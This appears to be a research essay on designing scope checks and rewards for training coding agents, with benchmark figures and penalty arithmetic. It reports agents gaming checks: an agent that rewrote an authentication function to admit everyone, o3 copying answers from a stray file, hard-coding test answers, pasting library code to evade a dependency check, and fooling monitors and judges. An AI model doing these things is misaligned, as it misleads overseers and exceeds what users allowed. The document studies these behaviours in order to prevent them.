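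The study ran Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI with six models, in 15 combinations and about 7,500 runs. Approval prompts were turned off, so the results describe agents working unattended. A wrapper recorded shell commands, the products' own event logs recorded file reads and edits that bypassed the shell, and files were compared before and after each run. Fixed rules, not a language model, judged each run, and a run counted as overeager if at least one trap fired.

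Two people reviewed 50 of the runs. The rules had flagged 25 of them, and the reviewers' combined judgment supported 19 of those flags. Most or all of the other six flags came from a known fault in one category, where a rule fired because there were no files left to inspect. The reviewers found no overreach that the rules had missed, but they had little chance of doing so because they saw the verdict, the list of traps that had fired and only the first 200 characters of the prompt.

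The following rates come from a repeat of the benchmark with newly generated scenarios. The Claude Code column covers only GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model, and each of the other columns is an average over two to five models.

| Kind of overreach | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 20.0% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Configuration | 45.0% | 20.0% | 42.0% | 0% |
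| Licences | 20.0% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Cleaning up too much | 8.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| All 24 categories | 12.4% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 2.3% |

Three of the four products overreached more often in the configuration scenarios than in the package scenarios. This doesn't show that agents are more careless with settings, because the two sets of scenarios may not be equally tempting. The samples are also small, and Claude Code's 20% for packages is 5 runs out of 25.

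A trap, like a scope check, only catches what its author thought of. In one scenario, a test fails with "unauthorized" and the user asks the agent to make it pass. One trap fires if the agent removes the login check from the admin page. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, left that check in place but rewrote the function behind it to let everyone through, with a comment where the authentication should have been. A second trap covered this, but the run would have counted as clean if the benchmark had only the first.

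### What happens when the prompt declares the limits

Qu and colleagues also ran an experiment in Claude Code with three models and 76 scenarios. They ran each scenario in two versions, which are identical except that one prompt includes a block stating what the user has consented to.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with limits declared | Overreach without |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
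| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM-4.6 triggered a trap in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) when the declaration was missing, and in none when it was present. For Anthropic's own model, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points without the declaration.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the full benchmark, which also varies the other features, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues describe the 76 scenarios as a hand-picked set that is probably more sensitive to the declaration. Results on that set were also unstable. Without the declaration, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 21.1% of the scenarios in one run and 6.6% in another. Overreach was lower with declared limits in every comparison, so the safest reading is that they reduce it by an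 amount that varies a lot with the scenario.

Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given a declaration checks its actions against the text instead of inferring the limits. A simpler reading is that the agent follows instructions, which is what users want. Under either reading, a test that lists what an agent must not touch measures whether the agent obeys the list. Users rarely provide such a list, so the test will understate overreach in ordinary use. For a similar reason, Singla and colleagues plan to run each DepDec-Bench task both with and without a stated dependency policy.

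This also affects how a developer should read results from training on scope checks. If every training prompt names the allowed files, an agent could learn to keep F at zero by reading the list. Its good record would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when a user writes only "fix the import job". Nobody appears to have tested this, but the gap between declared and undeclared limits makes it a reasonable worry.

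### Why the cause stays hidden

Agents' pull requests contain few new packages, and agents duplicate code. Training on the three scope checks would produce both patterns if agents responded by shifting their overreach from adding packages to writing code locally. But Ma and colleagues found duplication where no dependency was involved, and the small number of new packages has at least four other explanations. Hard-coded settings would be a more specific sign of this shift, but nobody appears to have counted them.

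Comparing products doesn't isolate the effect of a model's training either. In the main run of the OverEager-Gen benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands. Training can't explain the difference, because the model is the same. Qu and colleagues attribute it to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. Someone who saw only the OpenHands results might have credited the low rate to a scope reward.

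The final diff in a pull request also doesn't show whether the user told the agent not to add packages or refused an installation during the session. In the library study, maintainers merged 57% of the pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 73% of all pull requests. For Go, the figures were 31% and 83%, although only 16 Go pull requests added a dependency. A study of only merged pull requests would therefore find fewer new packages than agents proposed.

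Tracking one product over time has similar problems, because a new release can change the model, its instructions and its tools at once. No developer appears to have released two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained with scope checks.

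## Designing scope checks that hold up better under training

With the three checks alone, training on the import job teaches the agent to paste a library's code instead of declaring the library as a dependency. A developer can change where the limit applies, what the check detects, how much the check counts, and whether the agent can ask permission. The case for each change rests on related experiments and arithmetic.

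### Enforcing the limit in the environment

The container can make every file outside the allowed set read-only, block package installs, and restore configuration files before the tests run. An out-of-scope edit then earns no reward, and the developer doesn't need to choose a penalty weight. *LEGO-RL* protects test files in much the same way.

Thaman (2026) measured how much such limits help in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models a shell and multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs. The basic setup resembled common practice, with grading scripts and leftover metadata next to the input files. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50 MB log. It copied the answers from a file it came across, which took two tool calls, while searching the log takes about eight. Thaman then added four kinds of protection, first separately and then together.

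| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Remove metadata and directories the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Randomize file names or add codes that must carry through each step | 5.2% |
| Run the grader outside the container and protect its files | 3.8% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% without protection to 82.8% with all four. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but the combined reduction is 5.7, so the protections partly cover the same exploits.

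These models were tested but not trained in the protected environment, where training would have given them thousands of attempts to find the remaining exploits. Every model also exploited more on harder versions of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, went from 0% to 1.8%, although an increase that small could be chance for a single model. A limit that prevents exploits on easy tasks may therefore allow some on hard ones.

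The benchmark also compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, against 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in their whole later training. The published sample sizes imply about 275 scored runs per model, so 0.6% is one or two runs and 13.9% is about 38. The gap is too large to be chance, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. V3's reported rates for the four task families are all below 1%, yet with about 70 runs per family, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%.

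None of the tasks tests whether an agent copies code, which environment limits are worst at preventing. Read-only files don't stop an agent from pasting an installed library's source into `importer.py`, or from copying or monkey-patching a helper from `dates.py`.

A hard limit also prevents the proper repair when the crash comes from `dates.py`. The agent may learn to stop trying to edit other files, or it may learn only that such edits fail in this container and try them again on a user's laptop. The safest course is to keep the same limits when users run the agent.

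### Detecting copied code

The dependency check looks for a new line in the manifest. A better check would look for a library that the project didn't contain before, however it got there. *Clone detectors* do this by comparing a project's code with fingerprints of known libraries.

*JC-Finder* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) detects copied libraries in Java projects. It fingerprints whole classes from 9,965 popular libraries, ignoring variable names and line order. To test it, two experts spent two months labelling 1,000 GitHub projects and confirmed 167 copied libraries in 68 of them. The detector found 98.6% of these (its recall), and 69.8% of its reports were correct (its precision). An older method that compares single functions had a recall of 70.6% and a precision of 27.0%.

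By these figures, the newer detector made about 165 correct reports and 71 false ones. Some false reports came from tool-generated code, and others from classes that circulate on personal websites and belong to no package. A scan took 14.2 seconds per project on average, so scanning 12,000 rollouts would take about 47 hours of compute time, which a developer can spread over many machines.

The recall probably overstates how well the detector would do against an agent in training. The experts confirmed a copy only when a file path, comment, licence or author list showed its origin, so the test set leaves out copies that nobody could trace. The developers who made the copies in the test set also had no reason to avoid a detector. The method can match code with renamed variables and some changed lines, but it doesn't cover a rewrite that does the same job with different code, which is what an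 agent would produce from memory.

A detector also can't recognize a library missing from its reference database. *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a broader database of C code, with 61 million functions from about 190,000 repositories, raised recall by 22.65% over existing tools. For Go code, a database built with a selection method that needs fewer resources gave 86.69% precision and 89.67% recall.

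Compiled libraries bundled in Python packages pose a related problem. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) reports that current scanners either ignore these libraries or misidentify their origin. A method that traces their origin found the exact source in 73.4% of cases across 1,878 packages.

Even a correct report of copied code doesn't prove overreach. Zhao and colleagues found copied libraries in about 10% of nearly 8,000 projects, and developers often had sensible reasons for copying, such as needing only part of a library or using an algorithm its author had published on a website. A training task therefore has to specify whether copying is allowed. A developer can also run the detector on example solutions before training starts, when the agent can't adapt to it. Similar offline filtering worked for Khalifa and colleagues.

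### Detecting fixed settings and patched functions

No one appears to have measured how well a detector can find ordinary settings, such as a timeout of 30, that an agent writes into source code. The nearest parallel is software that searches for exposed passwords and access keys. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares nine such scanners on web applications. The best found 77.8% of the exposed credentials with a precision of 86.3%, while another found only 20.6%. A scanner for settings would probably do worse, because access keys often have a recognizable format and ordinary settings don't.

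A check that tests the program's behaviour doesn't have to recognize the code that causes it. For example, a test can change the time limit in `settings.yaml` from five seconds to seven and check whether the service's time limit changes too, once before the agent's patch and once after. If it changed before the patch but not after, the patch has disconnected the setting, whether through a constant, a default argument or an environment variable. Someone has to write such a test for each setting, and it can't detect a new constant for something that never had a setting.

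A similar test could detect monkey-patching. A script can load the program after the patch and compare the functions of `dates.py` in memory with those in the file. Some frameworks replace functions legitimately, so the script should flag only replacements that were absent before the patch. Both tests are proposals, and their error rates are unknown.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the developer adds a penalty p for copied code. The detector flags a share d of pasted libraries and, by mistake, a share f of in-scope fixes. In the import job, where pasting passes 88% of the time and the in-scope fix 60%, pasting earns 0.88 − p·d on average and the in-scope fix earns 0.60 − p·f. Training favours the in-scope fix only if

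p · (d − f) > 0.28

| Penalty p | Detection rate must exceed false-alarm rate by |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93 points |
| 0.6 | 47 points |
| 1.0 | 28 points |
| 2.0 | 14 points |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO training with a noisy checker that accepts good solutions at one rate and bad solutions at another. The share of bad solutions shrinks towards zero if the checker accepts good ones more often, and bad solutions come to dominate if it accepts them more often. A scope detector accepts in-scope fixes at the rate 1 − f and pasted libraries at the rate 1 − d, so the difference between the two rates is again d − f. In the model any positive difference is enough to drive out bad solutions, and a small one only slows learning. In the import job the difference must also outweigh the 28 points by which pasting passes more often.

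The Java detector gives a rough idea of whether real tools meet the condition. If its 71 false reports had fallen in 71 different projects, and a patch triggered one as often as a project did, f would be about 7%. The difference would then be about 92 points, slightly too small for a penalty of 0.3 but enough for 0.31. The same arithmetic gives the older method a difference of 39 points, which requires a penalty of at least 0.72. A patch contains far less code than a project, so the actual false-alarm rate is probably lower, but the detection rate probably is too, for the reasons given above.

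Raising the penalty compensates for a weak detector, but false alarms can then make an honest attempt at a hard task earn less than doing nothing. An attempt that passes with probability q earns q − p·f on average, where p is the penalty and f is the false alarm rate, while an untouched repository earns 0. With a penalty of 2 and a false alarm rate of 7%, the agent earns more by changing nothing on any task it solves less than 14% of the time.

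A gate avoids this, because a failed attempt loses nothing extra. With 7% false alarms, the in-scope fix earns 0.60 × 0.93 = 0.56 on average, which is more than pasting a library earns once the detector catches about 37% of pasted libraries. The gate therefore needs a detection rate 30 points above the false-alarm rate, a smaller gap than a penalty of 0.6 requires but slightly larger than a penalty of 1.0 does.

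The condition has to hold separately for every substitute. Suppose the agent can also rewrite the library from memory, which passes 80% of the time, and the detector flags 10% of rewrites and 5% of in-scope fixes. With a penalty of 1, pasting is no longer worthwhile, but the rewrite earns 0.70 and the in-scope fix 0.55. The penalty would have to exceed 4 to reverse that order. Under the gate, the rewrite still earns more, 0.72 against 0.57. A detector with a high average detection rate can therefore leave a substitute that earns more than the in-scope fix.

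### Detection rates fall during training

A detection rate measured before training describes only the copies that turn up then. To study how that changes, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately damaged checker. One version accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its true accuracy fell close to zero. Such a collapse could happen even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start.

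In the import job, the few pasted libraries that a detector misses probably share a trait, such as coming from packages outside its database. Training would make libraries with that trait more frequent, so d would fall even though the detector hasn't changed.

False alarms can also change a model's behaviour. When the checker in the same study rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. If a scope check flags an honestly written parser because it resembles library code, the agent might likewise learn to write parsers in an unusual style, which would lower the false-alarm rate but make the code worse.

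Egashira and colleagues also replaced the damaged checker with a correct one on some training steps. For milder faults, using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the accuracy. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step, and in most cases the model kept producing the pattern that fooled the damaged checker. For scope, the correct checker would be careful human review, which is far too expensive to use that often.

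Developers can update the detector during training, as the Qwen Team did with its list of suspicious patterns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a similar repair to a language-model judge. Researchers retrained the judge on the meaningless answers that had fooled it, and wrongly accepted answers fell from an average of 655 per run to 42. A new search still found other meaningless answers that the judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Wong and colleagues found that training against a monitor can also teach an agent to evade it.

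### Keeping some checks out of the reward

A held-out check is useful because the agent gains nothing by evading it, but it has to measure something the trained checks miss. In the reward-hacking benchmark *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) hid up to ten test cases per programming problem, expecting an agent that had hard-coded the visible answers to fail them. The hidden tests added little to what a language-model judge already found. Some honest solutions failed the hidden tests because they were slow or missed an unusual case. In three cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. Similarly, a second count of manifest entries would have the same blind spot as the first, whereas a clone detector or a settings test would not.

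The tasks should also be new to the agent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on incomplete tests with training on stricter ones. The incomplete tests raised the reward on training tasks by 8.37 points, while the difference on other tasks stayed within a preset margin. Reward on training tasks therefore reflects the behavior that was rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned. The undeserved reward was also concentrated in particular tasks, so an average can hide a few tasks on which the agent pastes a library almost every time.

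A developer can correct a held-out detector for its own mistakes. If it flags a share m of patches, the share that really contain copied libraries is

(m − f) / (d − f)

If a clone detector catches 98% of patches that contain a copy, wrongly flags 7% of those that don't, and flags 20.7% of all patches, then correcting for its errors gives a true share of about 15%. Pasting had reached that share in the import job when training should have stopped, and a held-out clone detector would have revealed it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, which would also show whether the correction still applies.

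A held-out check gradually becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between rewards. If a developer trains with ten versions of the reward and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that choice also favors versions that benefit from the check's errors, though far more weakly than thousands of gradient updates would. Once a check is added to the reward, the developer needs a new held-out check.

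### An experiment to measure displacement

A *displacement rate* would put a number on how much overreach the checks only move. Suppose one copy of an agent trains on tests alone and another on tests and the three checks. Reviewers then count the overreaching changes per 100 patches in each. C is the number that the checks count and U the number that they miss, with 0 for the copy trained on tests alone and 1 for the other:

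displacement rate = (U₁ − U₀) / (C₀ − C₁)

If C falls from 35 to 2 while U rises from 5 to 22, the rate is 17/33, or about 0.52. The rise in U offsets roughly half of the fall in C, but total overreach still falls from 40 to 24, so the checks did some good. A rate of 0 means no displacement, and a rate above 1 means the checks increased total overreach. A negative rate means overreach outside the checks fell too. If C hardly falls, the denominator is close to zero and the rate means little.

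The experiment could train copies of the same agent under these conditions:

| Training condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Tests only | Overreach without any scope signal |
| Tests, with penalties at random | The effect of a noisier reward |
| Tests and the three checks | The displacement rate |
| Tests, with read-only files and blocked installs | Whether environment limits displace overreach too |
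| Tests, the three checks and a clone detector | Whether pasting gives way to rewriting |
| Tests, the three checks and a way to ask permission | Whether asking replaces copying |

The tasks must tempt the agent to add a package, because if it does so in only 1% of attempts, the check has almost no behavior to displace. Researchers could adapt the 180 repository-package pairs from Singla and Davis by removing a feature that depends on the package and asking the agent to restore it. Other tasks should need no package, or need one that the user has approved, so that the experiment also detects underreach. The container needs access to a package registry, except in the condition that blocks installs. Only half the prompts should state the limits.

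Results from one model might not hold for others. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and they found no training studies of checkers for agents. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, larger models hacked more. Testing two model families in two sizes, with five runs per condition, would take 120 training runs. A first version with one model and only the first and third conditions would take ten.

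At regular points in training, the researchers would test each copy on unseen tasks and record the pass rate, the three counts and each form of overreach that the counts miss. People who don't know which condition produced a patch would judge a random sample, including patches that no detector flagged. Detecting a rise in uncounted overreach from 5% to 10% of patches takes about 430 independent patches per condition, and more if many come from the same task.

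### Letting the agent ask for an exception

Some requests can't be met within the limits, and an agent with no honest way to succeed has more reason to cheat. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Three coding agents hard-coded answers on 22% to 44% of these, compared with 0% to 2.1% of the 145 clear problems. This suggests but doesn't show that letting agents ask about faulty problems would help, because the sample was small and the agents had no way to report a fault.

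In training, the agent could have a tool for asking permission to change a package, file or setting. It would give a reason and wait for a simulated user to approve or refuse. An approved change would incur no penalty, because the user's approval means it is no longer overreach. Even a request for an unnecessary package has an advantage over pasting in the package's code, because the user sees the request and can refuse.

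The agent can game an exception tool by asking for everything. Suppose each request carries a penalty k and the simulated user approves it with probability a. In the import job, the agent passes 90% of the time with the package and configuration change and 60% without them, so asking gains 0.30·a − k. On a task that really needs a package, the pass rates are 90% and 20%, so asking gains 0.70·a − k. If the simulated user approves 20% of unnecessary requests and 90% of necessary ones, these gains are 0.06 − k and 0.63 − k, and a penalty of 0.1 discourages only the unnecessary requests. If the user approves everything, the same penalty discourages neither kind. The tool also still needs a detector for pasting, because undetected pasting earns 0.88, while asking earns only 0.90 even with certain approval and no penalty. Any penalty above 0.02 per request makes pasting the better choice.

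The agent could also learn to persuade the approver. Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that approved an answer that was only a colon, and a training run where 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them. A fixed rule for each task, like the dependency policies in DepDec-Bench, is harder to manipulate, but someone has to write it. A judge that sees the task and the repository but ignores the agent's stated reason would be a compromise.

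An agent can also use requests to avoid work. Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, so an attempt that ends with a question should not earn more reward than an honest failure. The agent should have to finish the task after each answer, including a refusal, and the developer should track how often it asks. No published experiment appears to have trained a coding agent with a tool for making requests alongside scope checks, so it is unknown whether an agent trained this way would ask real users sensible questions.
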